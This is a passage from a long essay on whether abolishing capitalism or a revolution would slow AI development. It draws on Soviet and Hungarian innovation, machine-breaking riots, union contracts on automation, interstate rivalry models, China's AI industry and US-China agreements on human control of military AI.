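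The Soviet bloc never managed to mass-produce advanced chips at a competitive cost, because the work requires purity and precision from a long chain of suppliers, and Soviet factories were notorious for unreliable supplies. If every country had a Soviet-style economy, AI would very likely advance more slowly because factories would work badly, which would also slow the arrival of new medicines and solar panels. Soviet leaders always wanted faster computers, so their failure to get them is not evidence that a socialist government would choose to slow AI down.

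Other kinds of socialism addressed some of the problems Kornai described but not others. Hungary abolished compulsory annual targets for firms in 1968 and gave managers more freedom. By 1987 it was casting more than half its steel continuously, several times the Soviet share. But the state kept rescuing firms that lost money, which Kornai called the "soft budget constraint", so managers still lost little by ignoring a better method.

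Yugoslavia's worker-managed firms sold their products in a market, and its computer makers mostly built on Western designs. Its most original home computer, the Galaksija, came from outside the big firms. The inventor Voja Antonić designed it around an American type of processor in 1983, when import rules kept foreign machines out of most homes. He gave the design away, and thousands of readers of a popular magazine assembled the computer themselves.

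Both countries were small, fairly poor and under one-party rule, so they are an imperfect guide to what a rich socialist democracy, which has never existed, could do. Benanav's design would bring back competition for customers and many separate sources of small-scale funding, which Soviet inventors lacked. It would not bring back the prospect of a fortune or a large pool of uncommitted capital. Kornai's reasoning suggests it would innovate better than the Soviet Union did but more slowly than the United States. Its effect on the direction of AI is harder to predict from history, because the Soviet public never had a vote on what computers were for, and Chileans had one for less than three years.

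## What workers' resistance has changed in the design and spread of machines

Workers have seldom had a vote on the machines they use, under any economic system. They have smashed machines, gone on strike, drawn up rival designs and bargained over contracts. They did all of this under capitalism, so their efforts help show how much people can alter a technology without replacing the economic system. Some workers kept a machine out of their district for decades, while others won only a larger share of the money it brought in.

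### The Luddites

In early 1811, stocking knitters around Nottingham began breaking into workshops to smash the frames they and their neighbours worked on. They claimed to follow "Ned Ludd", supposedly an apprentice who had smashed his frame with a hammer after being reprimanded. In 1812 the movement spread to woollen workers in Yorkshire and cotton weavers in Lancashire. Horn (2005), in *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution*, estimates that the Midlands bands destroyed about 1,000 of 25,000 frames, and that the first outbreaks in the three regions caused perhaps £100,000 of damage.

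Knitters objected to low pay and to "cut-ups", cheap stockings that employers produced by sewing together pieces of wide cloth. They were not objecting to a new machine, since the stocking frame was more than two centuries old. Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* finds that English machine-breakers generally challenged what machinery did to labour and did not oppose innovation itself. Some distinguished between designs. In 1779 a crowd near Blackburn destroyed every spinning jenny (a machine that spun many threads at once) with more than 24 spindles, but spared the smaller ones, which a family could work at home.

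The British government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites in 1812, more than Wellington had at the start of his campaign in Spain and Portugal. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime, and courts hanged more than thirty Luddites in 1812 and 1813.

The Nottingham knitters still won higher wages and a temporary end to cut-ups, and Yorkshire employers briefly stopped using shearing frames. Other English machine-breakers had more lasting success. An attack in Leicester in 1787 seems to have discouraged mechanised spinning there for a generation, and riots in the West Country between 1799 and 1802 kept out a machine for finishing woollen cloth until after 1815. Hobsbawm argues in *The machine breakers* that the labour movements of this period were more successful than later defeats made them look. But the West Country was losing its woollen trade to Yorkshire, and wool was losing ground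 to cotton. Workers there delayed the machine in their own district but not in the country as a whole.

### France after July 1789

On 14 July 1789, while Parisians stormed the Bastille, several hundred woollen workers marched into the manufacturing suburb of Rouen and burned textile machines. By the end of October, crowds in and around the city had destroyed more than 700 jennies, including nearly all those that manufacturers had recently bought from Britain or copied from British designs.

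In Troyes, rioters killed the mayor in September after placards accused him of favouring machines, among other things. The next day the city's rulers banned mechanised spinning, even though the ban put at least 800 people out of work. Leading firms quietly dropped plans to buy the latest English machines and turned to linen and fine hand-woven cottons.

Horn compares two inventors to show why such riots mattered more in France. After a mob broke James Hargreaves's first spinning jenny in 1767, he moved to Nottinghamshire, a county notorious for machine-breaking, and started again. Jacques Sauvade had spent six years and 5,000 livres on a workshop in Saint-Étienne that stamped forks and buckles out of rolled metal. A crowd burned it in September 1789. Sauvade spent two years seeking compensation, received 1,500 livres, and complained that the authorities would not look for the culprits for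 fear of upsetting a fragile peace. He eventually moved his fork-making to the Vosges, where local metalworkers accepted it and the industry prospered.

English employers could count on the army, while French employers faced crowds that had just helped bring down a regime. Horn concludes that most French textile manufacturers therefore put off mechanising until Napoleon took power a decade later, and that this delay helped give England a lead of about a generation. He developed the argument in a 2006 book. *The Path Not Taken* (2012), a review in the journal *Historical Materialism*, highlights his claim that the state's response to machine-breaking put France on its own path to industry, which historians have underestimated.

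Other historians, including Charles Ballot and Frank Manuel, did not think workers' hostility was a serious obstacle to French mechanisation. War disrupted trade and the supply of raw cotton, and the economic historian Robert Allen argues that French wages were too low for a spinning jenny to save its owner much money. Letters and petitions from Troyes and Amiens show that fear changed particular decisions about machines, but not how much of the gap between France and Britain it caused.

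If Horn is even partly right, a revolution slowed a technology that the revolutionary government wanted. The National Assembly compensated owners whose machines had been broken, and later governments kept promoting new ones. The delay came from disorder and employers' fear of it, and ended when a stronger state restored employers' confidence. A revolution today might also delay AI by frightening investors, whatever its leaders thought of the technology.

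### Threshing machines and Captain Swing

In August 1830, farm labourers in Kent began to attack threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and with a horse-powered machine one worker could do the work of five. Farmers received threatening letters from a mythical "Captain Swing". According to *Swing, Swing Redivivus, or Something after Swing*, there were more than 3,000 riots and other incidents in 45 counties over the next two years, and the rioters also called for higher wages and more generous poor relief.

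In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the unrest. They searched 118,758 issues of regional newspapers for advertisements mentioning the machines, mainly from people selling or letting farms and manufacturers naming their customers. They added machines listed in official farming surveys and compared the results with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without one.

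This difference does not prove that machines caused riots, because farmers may have avoided buying them where labourers were already restless. To test for cause, Caprettini and Voth used soil type, which they took to affect riots only through the number of machines. Wheat was the only grain worth threshing with the early machines, and it was harder to grow on Britain's heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil, but both had been about equally peaceful before 1830. Using only the differences in machine numbers that soil can explain, they estimate that each extra machine led to between 6.4 and 6.6 more riots.

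The average parish had 0.3 riots, so that estimate looks far too high, probably in large part because newspapers mentioned few of the machines in use. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these had had one advertised. If the records include about one machine in nine, each machine would have added closer to 0.7 of a riot, which is still a large effect. The method could also mislead if wheat-growing parishes suffered more in 1830 for some other reason, such as the bad harvest.

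The link between machines and riots was about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns as in those nearby, presumably because labourers near a town could find other work. It was also stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep animals, leaving them with fewer other ways to make a living.

### Whether the riots kept the machines away

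After the Swing riots, courts passed 252 death sentences, only nineteen of which were carried out, and sent more than 200 machine-breakers to Australia. Yet Hobsbawm thought the labourers who rioted were the most effective machine-breakers of all, because threshing machines did not return on the old scale.

Voth and Caprettini (2017, revised 2019) tested that claim in the working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines*, using advertisements for threshing and mowing machines between 1832 and 1853. Their sample was parishes within 35 kilometres of an attack on a threshing machine. A parish at an average distance from the riots adopted 42% more machines than a parish that had rioted. In a separate comparison, a parish at that distance had a third more inventors who took out patents in the decade after the riots.

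The published article leaves out both results, and they are weaker than the evidence that machines caused riots. Voth and Caprettini did not use soil or anything similar to separate the effect of a riot from other differences between parishes. The advertisements may also be unreliable, since a farmer in a district that had rioted might avoid mentioning his threshing machine in a newspaper.

The riots probably delayed the spread of the threshing machine in southern England for years and may have affected its design a little. Collins describes farmers who put their machines aside to placate the labourers, some on their landlords' orders. The machines spread faster after 1835, when farms needed more workers, and especially after 1850, when labourers were leaving the countryside. Even then, many farmers at first threshed only their wheat by machine and kept the flail for other grain. In the 1840s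 some tried hand-powered threshing machines, perhaps because these displaced fewer people.

Farmers also held back from using threshing machines because their local taxes supported unemployed labourers, so a farmer who dismissed his threshers might still have to help feed them. One Northamptonshire farmer told a visitor that his parish was crowded and short of work, and that he used a machine only when his men would rather do something else. An employer who replaces staff with AI today bears much less of the cost of supporting them, and Acemoglu wants taxes to close that gap.

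### Record-playback and numerical control

Machine-breakers usually attacked machines that others had already designed. In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble studied a case in which designers could still choose between two ways of automating the machine tools that cut metal parts. Until the 1940s, a skilled machinist controlled these tools by hand and decided how fast and how deep to cut.

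General Electric and a few other American firms developed record-playback just after the Second World War. A machinist made the first part by hand while a device recorded the tool's movements on tape, and playing the tape made the machine repeat them. With numerical control, a programmer in an office worked out the tool's path from a drawing and coded it as numbers on punched tape. In principle, the machine operator only had to load the metal and watch. This moved much of the skill needed for each new part from machinists to programmers, who worked more closely with management.

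Noble gave two main reasons why numerical control won. One was military money. In 1949 the US Air Force funded John Parsons, a manufacturer of helicopter blades, to develop it. Parsons brought in the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which demonstrated a working machine in 1952. By Noble's count the air force spent at least $62 million on the technology over about ten years. It also paid for more than 100 machines in its contractors' factories and promoted a programming language that required a large computer. Few small workshops could afford such a system, and in the late 1970s only about 2% of American machine tools used numerical control.

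The other reason was that managers wanted control. General Electric had been through a long national strike in 1946. Engineers told Noble that they and their managers liked numerical control because it took decisions about speed and output away from the machinist. He also found that the machines worked badly without skilled operators, who had to correct faulty tapes and allow for worn tools. From 1968, General Electric experimented with giving operators more responsibility at its plant in Lynn, Massachusetts. By Noble's account, the experiment showed promise, but managers ended it because they feared losing authority over the shop floor.

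Noble's critics think the air force's technical needs explain most of this. The air force wanted aircraft parts with curves too complex for any machinist to cut the first one accurately by hand, so there was nothing to record. Aircraft designs also changed often, and correcting numbers was easier than making a new recording. J. Francis Reintjes, a former director of the MIT laboratory, emphasised the engineering problems in his 1991 history. In a 1989 review of the research, Paul Adler and Bryan Borys argued that numerical control had on the whole raised the skill workers needed.

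The critics explain why the air force chose numerical control for aircraft, but not why firms making simpler parts wanted it too. Those firms may just have bought the system that already had a wealthy sponsor. Managers' wish for control over workers probably helped numerical control spread, though Noble's interviews cannot show that record-playback would have won without that wish. The air force was also a public agency preparing for war, and the Soviet Union, which had no shareholders, built numerically controlled machines in large numbers as well.

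Record-playback might not have protected machinists for long anyway. Kurt Vonnegut, who had worked at General Electric, wrote a novel, *Player Piano* (1952), in which engineers record a machinist's movements and then run many lathes without him. AI developers do something similar when they train models on people's writing and code. Whether a recording helps the worker depends on who owns it and how often the employer needs a new one.

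Norwegian workers showed that a union could influence how such machines were used after they reached the factory. In the early 1970s, the Norwegian metalworkers' union commissioned its own research on computers at work. A national agreement in 1975 gave employees the right to information about new systems and the right to elect representatives to deal with them. At the Kongsberg weapons factory, machine operators edited the programs themselves. The hardware was much the same as in America, but the Norwegian workers kept more of the skilled work.

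### The Lucas Aerospace plan

Workers at Lucas Aerospace, a British maker of aircraft components, tried to choose the company's products as well. The company was cutting jobs, and about half its business was military. In late 1974 a committee of shop stewards, the workers' elected representatives, met Tony Benn, the Labour government's industry secretary. He encouraged them to propose alternatives to redundancy. The committee wrote to about 180 outside experts and institutions but got only a handful of useful replies. It then asked its own members what they could make with their skills and equipment.

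The plan the stewards published in January 1976 contained about 150 product ideas, including heat pumps, kidney machines, wind turbines and a vehicle that could run on roads and railways. It also proposed remote-controlled tools that would follow a skilled worker's movements in dangerous places, such as the seabed, without replacing the worker. The stewards wanted to put the company's engineering to civilian use and keep the jobs, so the plan dealt much more with the direction of technology than with its rate.

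Some of the ideas were practical. Workers and sympathetic engineers built prototypes, including a road-rail bus, and other companies later sold heat pumps and wind turbines commercially. But Lucas's managers rejected the plan in 1976 and refused to negotiate. They said the company would stay in aerospace, and they had the legal right to choose its products. Although the stewards could strike against a closure, they could not easily force managers to develop a heat pump by striking.

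The plan also lacked political support. Benn had moved to another department before it appeared, and his successor told the stewards to deal with the company. National union leaders distrusted a committee that worked outside the official structure and united members of many unions. Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives won the 1979 election, and in 1981 Lucas dismissed Mike Cooley, one of the plan's leading authors. The campaign delayed some redundancies, but it did not change what Lucas made.

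Benanav's investment boards would have made a difference where the plan failed, because they would have let the stewards take their proposals to a body other than the company's management. A board might still have refused, since some of the products would have needed years of subsidy and Lucas had little experience of selling to households or hospitals.

### Writers and dockworkers

In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days. Studios had at first responded to its demand for limits on AI by offering annual meetings to discuss technology. The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the US Atlantic and Gulf coasts, went on strike for three days in October 2024 and ratified a new contract in February 2025. Both unions' agreements restrict technology, but in different ways.

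| | Writers, 2023 | Dockworkers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What employers may not do | Count AI-generated text as "literary material", or require a writer to use AI | Build fully automated terminals, or use equipment "devoid of human interaction" |
| What they may do on conditions | Give a writer AI-generated material if they disclose it; let a writer use AI if both agree | Bring in semi-automated equipment after the two sides settle staffing and job protection |
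| Unresolved question | Whether studios may train AI on writers' scripts; the union reserved the right to object | How much human work a "semi-automated" machine must leave |
| End of the agreement | 1 May 2026 | 30 September 2030 |

In the contract, "literary material" means work that earns a writer pay and credit. If a studio generates a script with AI and hires a writer to revise it, the studio cannot treat the software as the first author and pay the writer less. The clause protects writers' pay and credit but still lets studios use AI. The terms lasted less than three years, so the union had to bargain over AI again in 2026, when the models were much more capable.

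The dockworkers came closer to controlling the spread of a machine. In 2025 they kept a ban on full automation from an earlier contract and won a 62% pay rise over six years. According to press accounts, an employer who adds semi-automated cranes must also add a union worker for each one. That makes the cranes less profitable as a way to save labour, though an employer may still buy them to fit more containers into the same space.

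A comparison of US ports suggests that union contract clauses on automation matter. In 1960 the West Coast dockworkers' union accepted new machinery in return for a fund for its members' pay and pensions. The agreement shared the gains from mechanisation and helped it spread. The union accepted automation again in 2008, and several terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach have since automated much of their cargo handling. Atlantic and Gulf ports have automated less, although land costs and traffic volume also affect the decision.

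Dockworkers have unusual power because ships cannot easily avoid a whole coast. Even so, their union has constantly had to enforce its contract. In June 2024 it broke off talks, saying that an automated gate in Mobile, Alabama, was processing lorries without its members.

### Workers at AI companies

The writers' and dockworkers' contracts cover people who use AI or compete with it, but not the laboratories that train the models. Such contracts could slow frontier research indirectly if enough employers had to promise not to replace staff with AI, since investors would then expect less revenue from it. Unions would have to grow enormously to win that many promises in the United States, where only about 6% of private-sector workers belong to one.

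Employees of AI developers can affect frontier research more directly. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. Other companies took over the Pentagon work, and Google dropped the promise in February 2025. The protest changed the direction of Google's work for several years but did not slow AI research in general.

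OpenAI's staff used the same power for the opposite purpose in November 2023. After the non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. Altman was back within five days, and most of the board left. Many employees owned shares that they were about to sell at a high price, and many believed in the work. They would probably have made the same choice if they had owned the whole company, as some market socialists propose.

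## Whether rivalry between states would keep AI development going

Even if the staff owned every AI laboratory in a country, its government might still want AI because it feared other governments. Communist governments have feared other states as much as non-communist governments have.

### Railways, telephones and fear of the neighbours

Dafoe's theory that competition forces societies to adopt useful techniques relies mostly on a few cases, such as Tokugawa Japan. Milner and Solstad (2021), in *Technological Change and the International System*, tested a similar idea on twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They measured how much of each technology a country had per person, such as kilometres of railway or television sets, and how fast that amount grew each year. They excluded a technology once the country that used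 it most had begun to give it up, so that a country sending fewer telegrams would not be counted as falling behind.

They also needed a measure of how fiercely states competed. They reasoned that a government has more to fear when power is spread fairly evenly, because fewer disputes then have an obvious winner. For every year they averaged each state's share of six world totals: population, urban population, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel output, and energy use. They combined the average shares, written π, of all n states into an index:

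concentration = √[(Σπ² − 1/n) ÷ (1 − 1/n)]

The index would be 0 if all states were equally powerful and 1 if one state had all the power. In practice it ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

Technologies spread faster when the index was low. A fall of one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, was associated with a rise in the average growth of use from 4.26% to 5.6% a year. Use per head doubles in nearly 17 years at the lower rate and nearly 13 at the higher one. Changes in concentration also helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. This suggests, but does not prove, that rivalry came first.

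Sweden's railways show how rivalry between states might have this effect. By 1853 the Swedish parliament had been rejecting state money for railways for more than 25 years, and every attempt to build them with private capital had failed. When the Crimean War broke out, Swedish politicians began to worry about the country's security. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later became finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. The state started building the main lines, and by the early 1870s it was spending almost 15% of its revenue on railways. If AI investors lost confidence while governments were afraid of falling behind, governments might fund data centres in the same way.

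The results are less certain than the size of the study suggests. It has more than 80,000 observations, but concentration has only one value a year for the whole world, so it effectively compares fewer than 200 years of a single history. Milner and Solstad also found the link when they used 188 yearly averages, when they allowed for the Cold War and the years following each world war, and when they dropped steel and energy, which depend on technology, from the index. But some other change over the same decades could explain both trends.

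The study's finding also applies only to the adoption of technology. For these twenty technologies, Milner and Solstad found no link between the concentration of power and the pace of invention. Rivalry between states might therefore spread the use of AI in armies and offices without speeding up the development of better models. They add that their theory may fit poorly where a few powerful states can keep a technology to themselves, such as chipmaking equipment. They also did not test whether socialist states respond to rivals as capitalist ones do, because they controlled for how democratic a country was but not for who owned its industry.

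In their explanation, established interests usually block new technology until a foreign threat leads the government to override them. If that is right, people who want to resist AI from below, such as dockworkers and opponents of data centres, would find it hardest to win when their government felt most threatened.

### A race between two states

An example with invented numbers shows when removing profit would stop a race. Two states each decide whether to race to build more powerful AI or hold back. Let s be the strategic gain from being the only one to race, p the profit from racing, and r the risk that each racing programme imposes on both states.

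If one state races alone, it gets s + p − r and the other gets −s − r. If both race, their strategic gains cancel, and each gets p − 2r because there are two dangerous programmes. If both hold back, each gets 0.

If the other state holds back, racing is worthwhile when s + p − r is more than 0. If the other state races, racing is worthwhile when p − 2r is more than −s − r. Both conditions simplify to s + p > r, so a state races whenever that holds, whatever the other state does. The table sets r at 5 throughout.

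| What a state gets if | s = 3, p = 4 | s = 3, profit abolished | s = 6, profit abolished |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Only the other races | −8 | −8 | −11 |
| Both race | −6 | −10 | −10 |
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Its best choice | Race | Hold back | Race |

If the strategic gain is 3 and the profit is 4, both states race and each gets −6, though both would have preferred that neither raced. Abolishing profit in both countries stops the race, because the strategic gain of 3 is less than the risk of 5. If the strategic gain is 6, the race continues even without profit.

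If only one state abolishes profit in the first case, it holds back while the other state races alone. The shared risk falls from 10 to 5, so a revolution in one country would make AI development slower and safer for everybody. But the other state would get the whole strategic gain. People who fear extinction might accept that trade-off more readily than people who fear foreign domination.

In the example, ending profit could also make a treaty easier to keep, even if it could not stop a race by itself. Supporters of abolition seldom mention this benefit. When s is 6, both states would gain from a treaty, since 0 is better than −10, but each would be tempted to cheat. Cheating gains a state 5 if it can earn a profit of 4, but only 1 if it cannot.

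Real governments do not know these numbers, and changing the economic system could change more than p. Lenin argued during the First World War that capitalists' search for markets and places to invest drove the great powers into conflict. If he was right, ending capitalism everywhere would also reduce s. But communist states have fought each other. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and China invaded Vietnam ten years later. And p might not fall to zero, because a socialist government could want AI for cheaper goods or a shorter working week.

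### Weapons without shareholders

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of states developing a dangerous technology without a profit motive. Even in the United States, the chemical company DuPont built the reactors that made plutonium for the bomb for its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb despite losing around 27 million people in the Second World War and going through a famine in 1946–47. Two weeks after the Americans bombed Hiroshima, Stalin put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a crash programme. Prisoners did much of the construction, and spies supplied the design of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists tested a close copy in August 1949. The project suited Soviet planning because the leaders had one clear goal and a rival had already shown that it was possible.

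China's weapons work continued through the Cultural Revolution, which Mao Zedong launched in 1966 and which was openly hostile to profit, experts and much of the government. Universities stopped ordinary admissions, and Red Guards attacked teachers and officials. China still tested its first hydrogen bomb in June 1967, only 32 months after its first atomic bomb, and launched a satellite in 1970. The premier, Zhou Enlai, protected many weapons scientists, though a mob beat the rocket-materials expert Yao Tongbin to death in 1968. The turmoil delayed some projects, including long-range missiles, but did not end them. French manufacturers put off buying machines after 1789 because the authorities would not protect them, whereas Chinese leaders protected their weapons laboratories. A revolutionary government that valued AI could do the same for its data centres.

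The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a state may keep racing after its rival has stopped. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972, and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, an organisation that developed them under cover of being a civilian drug maker. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed bad meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. Some of the scientists later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and the treaty provided no inspections that could have corrected them.

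Other agreements between capitalist and communist states worked much better. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and they kept to it. Each could detect the others' explosions from fallout and shock waves. But all three kept testing underground, and France and China, which had not signed, tested in the atmosphere for years afterward. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each stationed inspectors at the gate of a factory in the other's country. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of breaking it. Milner and Solstad also note that the superpowers cooperated to stop nuclear technology from spreading to other countries.

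The United States and the Soviet Union made arms control agreements without either changing its economic system. Wanting the limits and being able to check that the other side was respecting them mattered more. Frontier AI would be easier to monitor than germ weapons in one way, because large data centres are hard to hide. But an inspector outside a data centre cannot tell whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, just as an inspector outside a drug factory cannot tell whether it is making vaccines or anthrax. A treaty would need inspectors inside the building, or reliable records of what the chips had been used for.

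### Is China a communist state in the race?

China, the country closest behind the United States in AI, is governed by a Communist Party, but its AI industry is neither clearly socialist nor clearly capitalist. Its example therefore doesn't settle whether socialism would stop the AI race.

The Chinese Communist Party sets the direction of the country's AI development. A 2017 government plan aimed to make China the world leader in AI by 2030, and the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for spreading AI through the economy. The party can also overrule investors in a way that American politicians rarely do. In 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. In 2021 the government barred companies that tutor children in school subjects from making a profit, which destroyed most of a large industry within months.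 A state body owns 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and appoints one of its directors.

Private companies build most of China's leading models. Liang Wenfeng started DeepSeek with money from his hedge fund. Moonshot AI raised money from investors including the online retailer Alibaba, and Zhipu and MiniMax sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The Chinese government also invests in AI, though much less than American private investors do.

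Chinese rules differ from American ones mainly in what they require of products. Since August 2023, companies that offer a chatbot to the public in China have had to respect "core socialist values" and, in many cases, undergo a security assessment. The United States has no national law like this. But the Chinese rules exempt systems that aren't offered to the public, so they affect the direction of AI products much more than the pace of frontier research.

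One reading is that China is a communist state taking part in a race, and that its leaders want AI for military strength, economic growth and control at home, with private firms as a convenient means. The tutoring ban supports this reading because it showed that the government could end an industry's profits. Since the government chose to promote AI, it must have its own reasons for wanting it.

China's chip policy also suggests that short-term profit isn't all that drives its AI development. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, on a "paucity" of Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip that China can buy under licence. He attributes this to China's effort to develop its own chips, which he thinks are probably many years behind. Companies interested only in next year's profits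 would presumably buy the better chip. If officials are keeping them from doing so, China is accepting slower AI progress now so that it can rely on its own chips later.

The other reading is that China is a second capitalist economy. The government usually estimates that private firms produce about 60% of national output. Most people work for wages, and the AI laboratories compete for customers and staff much as American ones do. In Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, for example, a researcher on Chinese AI policy says that China's big platforms keep their data closed and have little reason to share it with each other, though outsiders often assume that the country's large stock of data is a national advantage. A planner who cared only about national AI progress would make them share it.

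China's AI laboratories are capitalist by the definition used here, but they operate in a mixed economy where the state owns urban land, the largest banks and much of heavy industry. China is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if profit disappeared. It is better evidence that private profit and state ambition reinforce each other, and that removing one would leave the other. Without its private firms, China would probably still build AI, but more slowly and with less variety. DeepSeek, for instance, came from a hedge fund, not a government plan.

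### How long a lead would last

If the United States stopped developing frontier AI, others would eventually catch up. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen, though its data seem to end in late 2025. According to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026), Stanford University's AI Index puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. The two findings may be consistent, since a small gap in scores can still take months to close.

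The debate started again in July 2026, when Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a very large model that anyone may download. The blogger scaling01 (2026) reports in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests Moonshot published, but beat the newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Moonshot chose which tests to publish, so even these results probably overstate the model's ability.

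Open models would remain available if every American laboratory closed, and the best of them are well under a year behind the best closed models. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its index of capabilities. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year on that index, so 8 points amounts to nearly seven months of progress. The two figures can differ because scores jump when new models are released instead of rising steadily.

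How long an American halt would delay AI development depends on what followers do next. The table shows when they would reach the level that American developers would otherwise have reached in two years. It assumes that the followers start seven months behind, and the speeds it uses are also assumptions rather than forecasts.

| Followers' speed after the halt | Months to reach today's frontier | Months to reach the two-year level | Delay at the two-year level |
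|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7 | 31 | 7 months |
| Three-quarters | 9 | 41 | 17 months |
| Half | 14 | 62 | 38 months |

If followers keep up their speed, the world gains seven months. If they slow to half speed, it gains more than three years.

There are good reasons to expect some slowing. Followers know which methods are worth trying because leaders have already tried them, and some train their own models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation. Without leaders to follow, they would lose both sources of help and take on the expensive failures of exploring new methods. Qian says Chinese laboratories have far too few advanced chips and memory, pay about an eighth of what American laboratories do, and have much smaller staffs. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek employed about a twentieth as many people as Anthropic. China generates about twice as much electricity as the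 United States, but it cannot use that electricity to train frontier models without the chips.

An American halt would also reduce the fear that makes China hurry. But it would give China a chance to lead, and its government might spend more to take it. Some researchers in the United States would look for work abroad. People of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the leading AI researchers in the United States in 2025. Of 100 such researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. During those years, however, American institutions had the best computers and the highest pay, and a revolution that closed the laboratories would remove both.

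Anthropic's Dario Amodei writes, in a passage that Qian quotes, that any slowdown in democracies will be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". If democracies slow by more than that, he expects Chinese projects to pull ahead. Epoch AI puts the lead at about seven months on average, so a slowdown could last about that long under his limit.

Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks American officials keep finding new reasons to worry about China, such as its electricity or its engineers, most of which would make little difference to frontier models during a pause. "Get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against going slower. Amodei's rule also treats the followers' speed as fixed, although it is the least certain number in the calculation. The rule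 applies only to a unilateral pause. If China paused too, the United States could slow for as long as the agreement lasted.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have been discussing some of these risks. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not machines, must decide on the use of nuclear weapons, according to the Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz). At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

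On 20 September, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York and discussed a system for their governments to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). A few days later, Trump and Xi approved a channel for this and set up a regular dialogue. The two governments' announcements match closely, except that the Americans call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Before the next summit, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share good methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

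Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and not to let AI launch a major military operation by itself. The agreement was not in any written statement from the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and China's foreign ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control without mentioning military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement is also vague. For example, an officer who approves hundreds of targets chosen by a machine might or might not count as human involvement.

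None of these agreements limits how much compute a country may use or how capable a model it may train. They deal with how armies use AI and how governments warn each other, so they could make a race less dangerous without slowing it. The race continues. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in other countries. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that after the meeting, Trump said the two countries could work together on safeguards, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins".

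That remark is about power more than profit, though the two are hard to separate in a country whose leading AI companies are also among its most valuable. A president who agrees with it has a reason to continue AI development even if AI companies earn nothing. In the two-state example, he thinks s is very large. Talks could lower s by giving each side better information about the other, and could also lead to limits that both sides can check.

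A revolution in either country would put this cooperation at risk. The political scientist Stephen Walt argued in the 1990s that revolutions tend to bring a country closer to war, because its neighbours fear that the upheaval will spread, the new leaders fear that foreigners will try to reverse it, and neither side can judge the other's strength. Britain, France, Japan and the United States sent troops into Russia during the civil war after its revolution, and Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, less than two years after the Shah fell. A revolutionary government that wanted to stop building AI might therefore come to power when its rivals and its own generals felt most threatened.

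## Whether a revolution could come in time, and what AI does to its chances

A revolution might also come too late, because it can prevent a dangerous AI system only if it happens before a developer builds one. A government that took power later could put AI to other uses or give it new owners, but only if people can still overthrow the old government, and AI may make that harder.

### How soon powerful AI might arrive

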